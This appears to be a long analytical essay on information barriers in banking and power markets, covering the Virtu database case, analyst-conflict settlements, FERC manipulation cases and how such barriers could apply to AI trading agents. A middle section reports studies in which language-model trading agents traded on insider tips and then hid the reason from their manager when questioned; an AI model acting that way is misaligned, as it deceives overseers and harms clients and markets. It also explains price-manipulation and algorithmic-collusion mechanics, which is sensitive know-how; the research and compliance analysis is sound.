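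A restricted list can similarly reveal secrets. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 companies are about to receive takeover bids, and a bank is working on all 10 bids. It restricts trading in those companies, and in another 10 for unrelated reasons. A trader who finds a company on the list can put the chance of a bid at 50 percent instead of 1 percent. The trader cannot buy that company's shares through the bank, but may be free to buy shares in a competitor, which could be the next target. If the bank adds 80 companies at random, the chance falls to 10 percent, but its traders can no longer trade 80 companies that they could have traded legitimately. These figures are invented, and a real list would be less informative because it would also include deals that are already public.

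Traders cannot see a watch list, so it doesn't reveal the secret to them, but it also doesn't stop anyone from trading. For each secret, the bank therefore has to choose between a control that could reveal it and one that acts only after a suspicious trade. A firm would face the same choice with an AI agent. If the firm forbids the agent to trade in the last hour before a benchmark is set, the agent might infer that the benchmark matters to its owner.

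A bank's traders can also learn secrets from other banks, and a barrier inside their own bank can do little about that. Haselmann and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that German banks that lend together share information about takeovers.

### Clients' secrets and the bank's own interests

In the studies of leakage, the barrier hides a client's secret from a trader whom the bank judges by trading profit. The trader's reward still includes any gain from using the secret, so a trader who learns it has a strong motive to use it. This resembles the case of a trading program whose reward still includes the hidden contracts. The proposal for AI agents differs in that it hides the owner's own interest rather than a client's secret.

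A client's secret may be easier to hide than a bank's own interests. Takeovers and profit warnings are hard to predict, and in the worked model, hiding a stake removed only the part that varies unpredictably. A bank's own interests can last for years, and its employees can often guess them. For example, a fund manager employed by a bank can work out without a leak that the bank would like its borrowers' shares to keep their value. However, a firm can decide exactly what goes into a program's input, while a bank's traders talk to colleagues all day.

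A bank advising on a takeover can hold both confidential information about the bid and shares in the target. Bodnaruk, Massa and Simonov (2009), in *Investment Banks as Insiders and the Market for Corporate Control*, found that banks advising a bidder took positions in the target before the bid became public, and that larger positions went with higher prices for the target. The banks may have used their clients' secrets to choose profitable investments. But an adviser whose employer owns shares in the target also has a reason to let the client overpay. The bank's shareholding is then an outside stake, and hiding it from the advisers would be much closer to what a firm would do with an AI agent.

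A bank that owns a mutual fund might want it to support the share prices of companies that owe the bank money, even if that hurts the fund's investors. In *Asset Management within Commercial Banking Groups*, Ferreira, Matos and Pires compared bank-owned funds around the world with independent ones, and measured how much each bank-owned fund's holdings overlapped with its bank's borrowers. Bank-owned funds performed worse on average, but among funds based in the United States the gap was smaller, and performance was unrelated to the measures of conflict with the lending business.

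Swedroe, in *Conflicts Of Interest In Banks*, connects the American result with the country's requirement for information barriers. He also reports smaller gaps in countries with common-law systems, stricter fund regulation and more competition between banks. The United States has several of these features, so the comparison cannot show how much the barriers contributed and gives only limited support for hiding a firm's own interest. American-style rules also did not make ownership harmless everywhere. Emory (2013), in *Asset Management and Investment Banking (Digest Summary)*, describes a comparison of funds from 1990 to 2008 in which those owned by investment banks earned 0.46 percentage points a year less, after adjusting for risk, than those owned by other financial groups.

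A fund can also help its bank by holding less stock in the bank's borrowers. *Bank dependence in emerging countries* reports that mutual funds belonging to lending banks hold and trade less stock in the banks' foreign borrowers than other funds do. When fund holdings fall, the borrowers pay higher interest on their loans, which benefits the bank. The fund managers may have avoided these stocks out of caution about inside information or to protect the bank's lending business. In either case, a compliance officer who checked only for suspicious purchases would miss the behavior.

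## Virtu: a barrier that failed in the database

At the German banks, confidential information probably crossed the barrier through conversations or risk managers. Traders at Virtu, a US trading firm, may have needed neither, because according to regulators they could look up clients' confidential trades in a database, using a password that was common knowledge at the firm.

Virtu Americas, the subsidiary at the centre of the case, carried out orders for large institutions, usually for a commission, and also traded for the firm's own profit. The firm said it kept the two businesses apart. But the SEC (2023) alleged that from January 2018 to early April 2019, practically anyone at Virtu Americas and its affiliates could open a database of clients' completed trades, using either of two generic usernames and passwords that employees often shared.

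The records contained each client's name, the security, the direction of the trade, the price and the volume. According to the SEC's complaint, as quoted by the law firm Katten, completed trades were still valuable because the data was almost real-time and institutions often split a large order over several days. Suppose a pension fund wants a million shares and buys 200,000 on Monday. A trader who sees this can guess that the fund will buy more on Tuesday, buy shares before it does, and sell them to the fund at a higher price. If that adds five cents per share to the price of the remaining 800,000, the fund pays an extra $40,000.

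According to the complaint, Virtu nevertheless told clients that it protected their data with "information barriers" and "systematic separation between business groups". Sidley (2023) lists where such statements appeared, including public presentations, a letter to customers and answers to clients' questionnaires. Virtu also told some clients that only employees who needed the records could see them.

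### Why nobody knows who looked

A login normally controls who opens a database and records who did. If everyone uses the same login, the record shows only that someone opened it. The SEC alleged that Virtu did not know which employees were opening the database and so could not test for misuse.

Nobody has shown that a trader misused the records, and the SEC did not allege it. Virtu Financial (2023), the parent company, said it had given investigators more than 30,000 documents and none indicated improper access. That is some evidence in its favour, since written messages exposed much of the LIBOR manipulation. But the LIBOR traders had to ask someone else for a rate, whereas a trader with the password could read a client's record and act on it without writing to anyone. Virtu might learn more by comparing its traders' orders with what the clients did next, much as researchers did for the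 German banks, although this would not identify who had read the records.

Traders did use such information at ITG, a brokerage that Virtu bought in 2019. Global Trading's *Virtu comes out swinging against the SEC* reports that ITG had earlier paid the SEC $20.3 million in a case involving an undisclosed trading desk that used clients' confidential information.

Virtu blamed the open database on its recent acquisition of another firm, KCG, whose business it was moving into a single back-office database. It said that during the move, more employees than intended could "hypothetically" have opened certain records. It also said that it found the problem itself, had other controls in place, and told SEC examiners about the problem during a routine examination in 2019. It accused the SEC of bringing the case for political reasons, after Virtu criticised the agency's proposed rules. Alston & Bird's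 *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025) reports the allegation that Virtu identified the deficiencies in August 2018 but did not fix them until April 2019.

The merger explanation is plausible, and it doesn't require anyone to have decided to weaken the barrier. Databases control access by account, which may not match the departments described in a written policy. When two firms combine their systems, each brings its own accounts and job categories, and the people moving the data need broad access to keep the business running. Unless someone removes that access afterwards, the barrier can disappear even though the policy hasn't changed. The SEC (2025) also describes both a primary database and a backup, and restricting access to one would achieve little if the other stayed open.

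On 2 December 2025, a federal court approved a settlement in which Virtu Americas agreed to pay $2.5 million and accepted a permanent order not to violate section 15(g), which requires reasonable policies against misuse of confidential information. It did not admit or deny the allegations. The SEC dropped its other claims against the subsidiary and all its claims against the parent. The dropped claims included fraud charges that a judge had refused to dismiss in August 2024, according to National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025). At that hearing, both sides agreed that no earlier case had decided how section 15(g) applied, and the settlement leaves that question undecided. Shareholders have sued separately over the same database, and a judge let that suit go ahead in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virtu Financial Investors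 Advance Suit Over Trading Data Access* (2025).

### How an AI tool can pick up a secret

An AI tool inside a financial firm also has accounts and permissions, and it can read far more than a trader with a borrowed password. *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a legal analysis from the law firm Skadden by Michael, Griswold and colleagues, suggests extending information barriers to AI systems. A firm would separate its data by deal team, company or contractual restriction, limit which models and users can access each part, and require approval before a model uses sensitive data for research or trading.

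The most direct route past the barrier is a search tool. Suppose a bank gives its AI assistant one account that can search every shared folder, and a trader asks for everything relevant to a certain company. The assistant may return a memo from the takeover team. The log will show that the assistant opened the memo, but perhaps not who asked for it, so the bank has recreated the problem of the generic login. It can avoid this by running each search with the permissions of the person asking and recording that person's name. An agent that works without a user needs its own account, with access only to what its task requires.

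Memory is harder to divide because many agents keep notes from one task to use in the next, and several agents may share them. Michael and colleagues warn of "cross-deal contamination", in which agents put material from several deals into a shared knowledge base and a model then retrieves or infers one client's secrets while working for another. Even if the original file had the right permissions, a note about it has none unless the firm copies them over.

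A firm may also *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on the firm's own documents. This changes the numbers inside the model, and the firm can't set permissions on those numbers for each user. If the training data included takeover memos, anyone who can use the model might be able to get information from them, and deleting the memos afterwards doesn't undo the training. It is safer to leave such documents out or to keep a separate model for each side of the barrier.

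A firm needs logs to find out what a model has read, but a full log of questions and answers also contains the secrets. If the trading side's engineers can read the logs while fixing a fault, they have crossed the barrier. The log therefore needs its own access limits and a record of who opened it.

None of these controls covers tools that employees bring in themselves. Manabat's *Artificial Insider* cites an IBM-sponsored survey in which 80 percent of American office workers used AI at work but only 22 percent relied solely on their employer's tools. In a separate survey, 38 percent of employees said they shared sensitive work information with AI tools.

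The firm with 40 benchmark contracts can easily leave the position out of a trading program's input if that input is a fixed list of prices. If the agent is a language model with a search tool, someone also has to find every risk report, email and spreadsheet that mentions the contracts. Alston & Bird's advice after the Virtu case begins with mapping where confidential information is kept, and also includes testing the barrier regularly. The firm could, for example, plant a memo about an invented deal on the private side and check whether an agent on the public side can find it.

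### Telling a model not to use a tip

A firm should not count on a model to obey an instruction not to trade on secrets, even though giving that instruction would be much easier than keeping the secrets from it. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, showed why in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. They placed OpenAI's GPT-4 in a simulation as Alpha, a trading agent for an invented firm, WhiteStone.

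In the design Manabat describes, a manager emailed Alpha that the company was doing badly and needed better results. Alpha searched for low- and medium-risk trades and found nothing promising, and another employee forecast a falling market. Then a colleague told Alpha about a coming merger and warned that trading on the news was not allowed. Alpha could buy the shares anyway, and it then had to report to the manager and answer questions. In some runs it bought them, hid the real reason and kept hiding it when asked directly. Alpha usually wrote in its reasoning that the trade was unethical and illegal.

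GPT-4 is now several generations old, but researchers still use the scenario. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran it on seven models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They varied the instructions from ethical to ruthless, varied the pressure in five ways, and ran each combination 100 times. No prompt told the agents to use the tip or hide it. They tested single agents and teams of three, and another model judged the results.

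| Share of all runs | Single agents | Teams of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35% | 68% |
| Traded, hid the reason and kept hiding it when questioned | 31% | 62% |
| The same deception, after honesty training | 16% | 30% |
| The same deception, after a second stage of training | 6% | 15% |

The honesty training contained no examples of insider trading, so the improvement carried over from other situations. In the second stage, each model wrote its own answers, and training moved its word-by-word probabilities towards those of an honesty-trained model no larger than itself. This is encouraging for firms that have to let a model see secrets, but after the first stage, 24 percent of single agents and 37 percent of teams still traded on the tip. All seven models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, so these rates are a poor guide to how a current system would behave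 at a bank.

The agents in each team had separate jobs, but there was no information barrier between them. One agent gathered public and private information, a second recommended a trade, and a third made the decision and reported it. In the main version, each passed on everything the earlier agents had written. A firm could instead keep the tip with the first agent, although a strong recommendation to buy one company's shares might still reveal it, just as a risk manager's limit could at a bank. Onyame and colleagues did not test this.

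Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, disputes that the 2023 result is evidence that a model formed its own intention to deceive. The prompt supplied Alpha's role and goal, and the model's words were partly random, so a false report might not have been its preferred answer. He rebuilt the scenario with two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and measured how strongly each favoured denying that it had received inside information. When the manager did not already know about the tip, the preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. The effect depended heavily on wording, at 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones.

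The objection matters less to a bank than to someone judging what models are like, because the bank has an illegal trade and a false report either way. The more useful part of Shkolnikov's result for a bank is that both models were more likely to deny the tip when the manager had no other way of knowing about it. A compliance officer who asks an agent whether it used inside information is usually in the same position as that manager, and needs a record of what the agent read, kept by something other than the agent.

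### When the model knows and no employee does

Suppose a bank's AI trading agent finds a takeover memo and buys the target's shares before any employee notices the memo or the trade. A court can't convict the agent because it is not a legal person.

In the United States, insider trading requires an intent to deceive or something close to it. Michael and colleagues expect the SEC to look for that intent in the people around the model, such as an employee who gave it access to the memo while knowing what was in it or deliberately avoiding finding out. Courts disagree about whether a trader must have used the secret or merely known it at the time, and the SEC's own rule favours the second view, so an explanation of the model's reasoning may not help much. Section 15(g) is the more immediate risk, because a firm can violate it by leaving the memo within reach. Michael and colleagues knew of no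 reported case of insider trading by or through an AI model.

EU law may apply to the bank more easily. The Market Abuse Regulation forbids anyone who possesses inside information from trading on it. In *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation*, Poelzig and Dittrich (2025) argue that a firm is responsible for the trades of an AI it uses, as it would be for an employee's, and that the firm can possess information in its systems even if no person has read it. Their interpretation is not settled law. The regulation already protects firms that take effective measures to stop employees from trading on inside information, and Poelzig and Dittrich explore extending that defence to AI, which they call "compliance by design".

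A record of the model's inputs would be central to such a defence. Insider trading depends on having the secret, so a complete record showing that the memo never reached the model would rebut most of the charge. Such a record proves little against a charge of benchmark manipulation.

Such a record would not have to rule out a good guess. Poelzig and Dittrich explain that conclusions drawn from publicly available data generally don't count as inside information under EU law, even if only one firm has the AI needed to draw them. For example, a firm may use a model to predict a retailer's sales from satellite pictures of its car parks and trade on the prediction. US law similarly lets analysts combine public information with non-public details, as long as none of those details is material on its own and no duty of confidentiality forbids their use.

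## Stock analysts and power traders: removing the gain instead of hiding it

A stock analyst at an investment bank can easily find out which companies pay the bank to sell new shares, because the cover of the prospectus lists the banks handling the sale. The analyst also tells investors whether those shares are worth buying, so the bank's fees are an outside stake that can't be hidden for long. Electricity traders can have an equally visible stake, because one desk may hold contracts on a power price and also place the bids that move it. In both cases, US regulators mostly tried to remove the gain rather than restrict what the agent knew.

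### Analysts and their banks' clients

During the share boom of the late 1990s, a favourable rating from a bank's analyst could help the bank win work on a company's next share sale or merger, and many analysts earned more when it did. Investors who trusted the ratings lost money. In April 2003, the SEC, New York's attorney general and other regulators announced settlements with ten large firms over the influence of investment banking on their research (SEC, 2003). The firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and reorganise their research departments.

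The settlement barred bankers from influencing analysts' pay. Firms could no longer base that pay on investment banking revenue, although they could still consider the results of the firm as a whole. Research departments got their own managers, so a banker could not get an analyst fired for giving a stock a poor rating. Bankers and analysts could discuss many subjects only with a lawyer or compliance officer present, a practice called chaperoning. Analysts also could not help bankers pitch for business.

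The pay rule removed most of the stake from the analyst's reward. Separate supervision addressed selection, because bankers had been able to influence which analysts the firm kept. Only the limits on contact resembled hiding. They made it harder for a banker to pressure an analyst or mention a deal that was not yet public, but they did not conceal who the clients were.

### What happened to the ratings

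*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared analysts' ratings before and after the settlement and the industry rules that came with it. Favourable ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and unfavourable ones became more common and less informative. Before the changes, analysts were more likely to recommend a company if their bank had business with it. Afterwards that link disappeared, but analysts were still reluctant to give their banks' clients unfavourable ratings.

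Many firms also replaced their five-grade rating scale with a three-grade one in this period, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. When a firm regrades every company under the new scale, many ratings change even if no analyst has changed an opinion. The share boom had also ended, so analysts had ordinary reasons to be more pessimistic.

Madureira (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*, notes that the new industry rules applied to all brokerage firms, but the settlement applied only to the largest. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, used this difference to study how much more favourably analysts rated companies that had a relationship with the analysts' own bank. They found that this bias fell substantially at the banks that had settled, but found strong evidence of it at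 other banks both before and after the settlement.

The falling market and the industry rules affected both groups, so neither can easily explain the difference. The rules already banned paying analysts for specific banking deals and putting bankers in charge of research. Bias persisted at the other banks, which suggests these bans were not enough by themselves.

It is much harder to tell which part of the settlement worked. Every bank that settled accepted the pay rule, the separate managers and the chaperones together, and had also just publicly paid a large fine. Corwin and colleagues interpret their result as a rise in the expected costs of bias, but fear of further penalties would explain that rise at least as well as the pay rule would. The settling banks were also bigger and more closely watched than the others. Still, the evidence shows that bias can fall a great deal while analysts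 know who the clients are.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the research and found that studies generally linked the settlement and the industry rules to better recommendations. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a later study that found an improvement for institutional investors but not for ordinary ones. This may be because large investors still pay for research through their trading, so analysts gain by serving them well.

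### The end of the settlement

The settlement's special terms no longer bind the banks. The SEC agreed on 5 December 2025 to end the remaining terms, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), and FINRA's *Global Research Analyst Settlement Retirement* reports that the federal court in New York has approved the change. The banks had argued that a 2015 industry rule, FINRA Rule 2241, made the old terms unnecessary, and Simpson Thacher's *SEC Agrees to Terminate Remaining Undertakings Under the Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) also describes them as largely superseded.

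Rule 2241 keeps bankers from supervising analysts or setting their pay, and still bans pay based on particular deals, but it is looser than the settlement about contact between bankers and analysts. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) explains that the settlement often required a chaperone, whereas the rule relies on information barriers and written policies and allows harmless conversations. The banks complained that chaperoning got in the way when, for example, a client asked for an introduction.

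In a statement carried by Markets Media, SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda blamed the settlement for a decline in research on small and medium-sized companies since 2004. The settlement could well have contributed, since banking fees had helped pay for research. But trading commissions, the other main source of research funding, also shrank in those years, and the timing of the decline is only weak evidence that the settlement caused it.

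The banks that the settlement still covered in 2025 now operate under Rule 2241, the successor to the industry rules that applied to everyone in 2003. Under those earlier rules, bias persisted at banks outside the settlement. Rule 2241 is broader, so the bias may not return. If it does, researchers will have a second chance to find out what the settlement's extra terms achieved.

### How a losing bid can pay

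Electricity traders can profit from a loss in much the same way as the Michigan manipulator. In most of the United States, a grid operator runs one auction for power to be delivered the next day, called the *day-ahead market*, and another just before delivery, called the *real-time market*. Prices also differ from place to place. When a power line is full, which is called *congestion*, customers at one end cannot get any more of the cheap power from the other end, so their price rises.

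A *virtual bid* is a purchase or sale in the day-ahead market that the grid operator automatically reverses in the real-time market, so the trader never handles any electricity. A trader who buys 10 megawatt-hours at $30 each makes $50 if the real-time price is $35. Grid operators allow these bids because traders who trade on the difference between the two prices tend to shrink it.

A *financial transmission right* pays its holder the day-ahead price at one place minus the price at another, for a fixed number of megawatts. A company that generates power in a cheap area and has promised to deliver it in an expensive one can buy these rights to cover the cost of congestion. Other traders buy them to speculate.

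*Limits to Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (Birge, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2017) shows with a small example how the two instruments combine. Power costs $10 at point A, and a line carries up to 100 megawatts from there to point B, which has no power plants. Buyers at B want 120 megawatts minus one for each dollar of the price. The line fills up, and the price at B settles at $20. A trader who paid $10 a megawatt for rights to 100 megawatts from A to B breaks even.

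The trader then places a virtual bid to buy 10 megawatts at B at any price. The line still carries only 100 megawatts, so the price at B must rise to $30 to bring demand down to that level. The real-time price at B is $8.

| | Without the virtual bid | With the virtual bid |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead price at B | $20 | $30 |
| Profit on the virtual bid | 0 | −$220 |
| Profit on the transmission rights | 0 | $1,000 |
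| Total | 0 | $780 |

Real buyers at B now get 90 megawatts in the day-ahead market instead of 100, and pay $10 more for each. The trader needs only 22 megawatts of rights to cover the loss on the bid, and the gains on any additional rights are profit. Ledgerwood (2012), in *Using Virtual Bids to Manipulate the Value of Financial Transmission Rights*, uses this relationship between position size and profit to calculate a level of virtual bidding that suggests manipulation. He says an accuser should also have other evidence of intent.

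### Constellation's swaps

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale power markets, brought a large case of this kind against Constellation Energy Commodities Group. Constellation's outside stake was mainly in swaps whose payout depended on a month's average day-ahead price. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2012) describes its enforcement staff's findings on Constellation's trading in New York and New England between September 2007 and December 2008.

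In January 2008, Constellation's contracts in one New York zone meant it stood to gain from a higher price on about 7,100 megawatts in each peak hour. Its traders placed virtual purchases of roughly 500 to 800 megawatts there and exported real power to Ontario, both of which pushed the price up. By February the company stood to gain from a lower price instead, on about 2,600 megawatts, and the traders switched to virtual sales and imports. These trades routinely lost money across the sixteen months. When the traders were active in that zone at peak hours, they accounted for 24 to 79 percent of all virtual trading there.

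Constellation paid a $135 million penalty and gave up $110 million in profits and interest, without admitting or denying the violations. In its training materials, Constellation had told traders not to lose money in one market to benefit a position in another, and had warned that FERC would probably consider this manipulation, but according to FERC's staff, the traders did it anyway.

Hiding the swaps might have worked unusually well here because the position changed direction. But the head of the desk held the swaps and supervised the people who placed the bids. On at least two occasions, including January 2008, his supervisor held the swaps in a separate trading book while the bids stayed in the original one. The bids still followed the swaps, because only the accounts were separate.

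FERC's staff counted this supervisor as upper management and alleged that he took an active part in the scheme, so they concluded that upper management understood how the bids related to the contracts. Yet no one at that level reviewed the trades, which were available in the company's database. The risk managers worried about the size of the positions, but their concern had no effect. FERC began investigating after two anonymous calls, then spotted the losing virtual trades through its own surveillance. When New York's grid operator asked about the bids, Constellation attributed them to market fundamentals and did not mention the swaps.

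### Steady losers in the Midwest

Birge and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in the market run by MISO, the grid operator for much of the American Midwest. Day-ahead prices there were usually a little higher than real-time prices, so virtual traders should have made money by selling in the day-ahead market. Some large traders bought instead. A few kept trading through more than a year of steady losses, which makes little sense unless they were gaining somewhere else.

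Until April 2011, MISO charged virtual sellers fees that were on average larger than the price gap, which kept out traders whose trades might have closed the gap. In 2010 and early 2011, places where more transmission rights ended had more virtual buying relative to selling. Rights also tended to earn more where virtual buyers earned less. After MISO cut the fees, neither relationship was distinguishable from zero.

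These correlations are suggestive but weak, accounting for less than 1 percent of the variation in the data. The researchers also could not tell from public records which virtual bidders owned transmission rights. Some losses had an innocent explanation. The trader who lost the most, about $15 million, also bought real power for customers and was probably paying for protection against price swings. The researchers left such buyers out of their main tests.

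FERC accused Louis Dreyfus Energy Services of making virtual purchases at a point called Velva to raise the value of its transmission rights. Birge and colleagues used FERC's description to work out which anonymous bidder was the company, so they could examine its trades more closely. Its purchases at Velva lost $132 on average, or $273,000 in all. In the hours when it bought, Velva's day-ahead price was $6.73 above the real-time price, compared with a gap of $1.28 across the market in the same period. Birge and colleagues report that the trader had written his graduate thesis on this form of manipulation. The company settled in 2014 for $7 million.

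The change after April 2011 suggests a remedy that requires no information about anyone's contracts. If a trader pushes up the price at B, another trader can profit from the gap by making a virtual sale there, which brings the price back down. The manipulator then has to buy more to get the same effect. This works only if enough traders can afford to compete at B.

### PJM's forfeiture rule

Under a rule dating from 2000, PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, can take back a trader's profit on a transmission right if the trader's own virtual bids made the right more valuable. In the example of A and B, PJM would take back the $1,000 and leave the trader with the $220 loss. As in the worked model, a trader whose reward excludes the outside gain has no reason to lose money to move the price.

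FERC's *Order on Remand* (2024) explains the three conditions of the current version. Together, the trader's virtual bids must account for a flow of at least 0.1 megawatts and more than 10 percent of a congested line's limit. The bids must widen the day-ahead price difference beyond the real-time one. The flow must also be in the direction that makes the right more valuable. A trader whose bids bring the two prices together keeps the full gain, and such bids usually make money by themselves.

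If all three conditions hold, the trader forfeits the value that line added to the right in that hour, up to the right's profit for the hour. PJM doesn't have to estimate what the price would have been without the bids, which is the difficult step in a path-specific objective. But without that estimate, a trader can also forfeit money that ordinary congestion would have brought in anyway.

The rule also doesn't depend on intent, so it would apply to a learning program exactly as it applies to a person. If the program's reward included the forfeitures, training would give it much less reason to inflate the value of the rights.

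Traders and regulators have argued for years about how easily the rule should be triggered. FERC's *Order on Section 206 Investigation* (2017) found that PJM's old method, which examined virtual bids one at a time, was no longer just and reasonable. PJM began using a replacement that could trigger a forfeiture when a virtual portfolio added as little as one cent to a right's value. Forfeitures rose by $9.1 million between 2016 and 2017. The power companies Exelon and NextEra told FERC they had stopped using virtual trades to manage the risks of supplying their customers.

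PJM's independent market monitor replied that traders had adapted and that forfeitures were falling. In its *Order Rejecting Compliance Filing, Directing Further Compliance, and Dismissing Complaint* (2021), FERC was not persuaded, because traders might have adapted by giving up useful hedges. Any evaluation of such a rule has this problem, since a fall in suspicious trades may mean less manipulation or less legitimate trading, and it is impossible to tell which from the forfeitures alone. According to PJM's *FERC Issues Order on Revised FTR Forfeiture Rule* (2022), the current version took effect in February 2022. It takes back only the profit connected to the affected line, whereas earlier versions could take the right's entire profit for the hour.

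XO Energy, a trading firm, wanted the rule to apply only when a trader's transmission rights gained more than the virtual bids lost. It argued that the trader would otherwise have no reason to manipulate the market. The firm reported forfeiting $4.3 million in 2019, although its rights had brought in only $1.4 million. In 2023, a federal appeals court found that FERC had not properly answered the firm's argument.

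In its 2024 reply, FERC described a trader who owns a right that is already losing money. The trader loses another $1,000 on virtual bids to shrink the loss on the right by $2,000. The right still shows a loss, so a test based on its total profit could miss a manipulation that left the trader $1,000 better off. An unrelated loss on another right could hide the gain in the same way. XO is correct that a scheme is worthwhile only if it gains more than it costs, but its test compares whole portfolios when it should measure how much the bids changed them.

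### What it costs to keep a trader ignorant

PJM can take back the gain because it runs both markets and sees both positions. It could not easily do the same with swaps like Constellation's, which firms trade with each other or on outside exchanges. The Midwest study could not match bidders to rights, so it could report only correlations. A firm that hides its contracts from a trading agent therefore still needs someone who sees both the contracts and the agent's trades. Steady losses on the trades are a warning sign, but without seeing the contracts, a monitor cannot tell whether the losses come from manipulation, hedging or bad judgement.

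For stock analysts, the public can do some of this checking. Brokerage firms have to publish what share of their ratings are favourable, neutral and unfavourable, and how many of the companies in each group were recent banking clients. Any investor can therefore see if a firm recommends nearly all its clients but only half of other companies. This is possible because the clients' identities are not secret.

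A trader can also break a rule out of ignorance. PJM combines the positions of companies under common ownership, because a firm could otherwise put its rights in one subsidiary and its virtual bids in another. If a firm hides its rights from the trader who places its virtual bids, those bids may still raise the value of the rights and cost the firm its profit. That trader has no way to avoid this, and even well-informed traders found it difficult under the one-cent version of the rule. Exelon described one 200-megawatt virtual trade that cost it $47,000 in revenue from rights it was using to protect its power plants against congestion.

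Some legitimate trades require knowing the firm's position. Suppose a firm owns a right to one megawatt from A to B. The right pays according to day-ahead prices, but the firm delivers power in real time and wants protection against real-time prices. Birge and colleagues show how the firm can convert the right into that protection by making a virtual sale at A and a virtual purchase at B. The prices below are invented.

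| | Day-ahead prices: $10 at A, $30 at B; real-time prices: $12 at A, $50 at B |
|---|---|
| Transmission right | 30 − 10 = $20 |
| Virtual sale at A | 10 − 12 = −$2 |
| Virtual purchase at B | 50 − 30 = $20 |
| Total | $38, the real-time difference between A and B |

A trader who has never heard of the right doesn't know which two places to choose or how many megawatts to trade. An observer also needs to see both positions to tell a hedger from a manipulator, because the hedger's purchase at B is the same kind of bid that the manipulator made. The hedger's virtual bids match the right megawatt for megawatt, whereas the manipulator bought 10 megawatts to raise the value of 100. Such conversions made up only about 0.2 percent of accepted virtual bids in the Midwest, but the firms that supply customers have many other exposures that a trader must know about to hedge.

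A firm could have a second desk work out the hedge and send only the order, such as a sale of one megawatt at A and a purchase of one at B, to the trader who doesn't know about the rights. But the second desk then knows about the rights and chooses the bids, so it faces the same temptation unless the firm keeps profits on the rights out of that desk's pay.

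## Learning algorithms that exploited what they could not see

In the worked model, a program could profit from contracts it never observed, as long as its reward included them. The nearest experimental evidence comes from several groups of economists who let learning programs set prices in simulated markets without showing them what their rivals were doing. The programs still often kept prices well above the competitive level.

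Firms that undercut each other earn less than a *cartel*, a group of firms that set prices or output jointly. Economists call keeping prices high together *collusion*, whether or not the firms have an explicit agreement. They often measure it by profit, on a scale from 0 percent (ordinary competition) to 100 percent (a perfect cartel). Regulators could try to stop programs from colluding by withholding data about rivals from them, which is much like hiding a stake from an agent.

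### Producers that see only the market price

Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, simulated two firms that each decide how much of the same product to make. The price equals a demand figure, randomly set at 290 or 310, minus the firms' combined output, and production costs nothing. If the firms compete, each makes 100 units and earns an average of 10,000 a period. As a cartel, each would make 75 and earn an average of 11,250.

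A Q-learning program ran each firm, using a table with an entry for each combination of last period's price and the firm's next output. The program saw that price but not its rival's output or the demand figure, so it often couldn't tell whether its rival had cheated. If a firm made 80 units and the price was 130, its rival might have made 80 while demand was low, or 100 while demand was high.

The programs still got 76 percent of the way from competitive profit to cartel profit, which is about 10,950 a period. The researchers also ran versions in which the programs saw both firms' outputs, and versions in which demand never changed.

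| What each program saw | Constant demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms' last outputs | 84% | 80% |
| Only the last price | 90% | 76% |

With constant demand, hiding the outputs increased collusion. The price revealed total output exactly, and each program had only a few dozen prices to learn about instead of 225 pairs of outputs. Calzolari and colleagues suggest that having fewer cases helped the programs learn better, or that simpler strategies were easier to coordinate. Deleting an input can therefore make a profitable strategy easier to find if the remaining inputs carry the same information. When demand was random, hiding the outputs reduced collusion, and more so when demand varied more. With demand ranging from 250 to 350, the programs reached 72 percent when they saw only the price and 84 percent when they saw the outputs.

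The programs used price wars to sustain collusion. When the researchers forced one trained program to overproduce for a single period, the other increased its output in response, and both then gradually returned to their old levels. Each program remembered only one price, so it couldn't track how long a price war had lasted. On average, the programs responded to a low price with enough extra output to punish the rival, but little enough for the price to partly recover. The higher price then led to a milder response in the next period, and this continued until the price war ended. Low demand also set off price wars, because the programs couldn't distinguish it from cheating.

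### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, gave their programs even less information. Two sellers chose prices between $0.10 and $1.00, and each seller's program received only that seller's profit, with some random error. Each program was designed as if its seller had no competitor. For each price, it calculated the average profit so far, added a bonus if it had rarely tried that price, and chose the price with the highest total. This is a standard way to balance earning money now against learning about other prices.

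The competitive price was $0.40 and the cartel price was $0.80. After two million periods, the median price was $0.47 when the noise in the profits was ten times the signal, $0.64 when they were equal, and $0.75 when the signal was ten times the noise. If both sellers charge $0.75, each earns 98 percent of the extra profit a cartel would bring, according to the demand formula.

This happened because the two programs ended up raising and lowering their prices together as they experimented. In this market, a seller that raises its price by ten cents loses 0.09 units of sales if its rival's price stays the same, but only 0.03 if the rival raises its price too. A program that doesn't account for the rival attributes the smaller loss to its own price, so it overestimates how profitable high prices are. For a version with two possible prices and no noise, Hansen and colleagues proved that the programs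 choose the same price in every period from the third onwards, and that they charge the low price less and less often.

These prices stay high without any threat of punishment. If one seller stayed at $0.75, the other could earn about a quarter more by cutting its price to $0.52. The program doesn't make this cut because its estimate of the result is wrong, so its lack of information helps keep prices high. When each program chose a random price in 1 percent of periods and otherwise the one with the best average, prices fell to $0.41 or $0.42 at every noise level.

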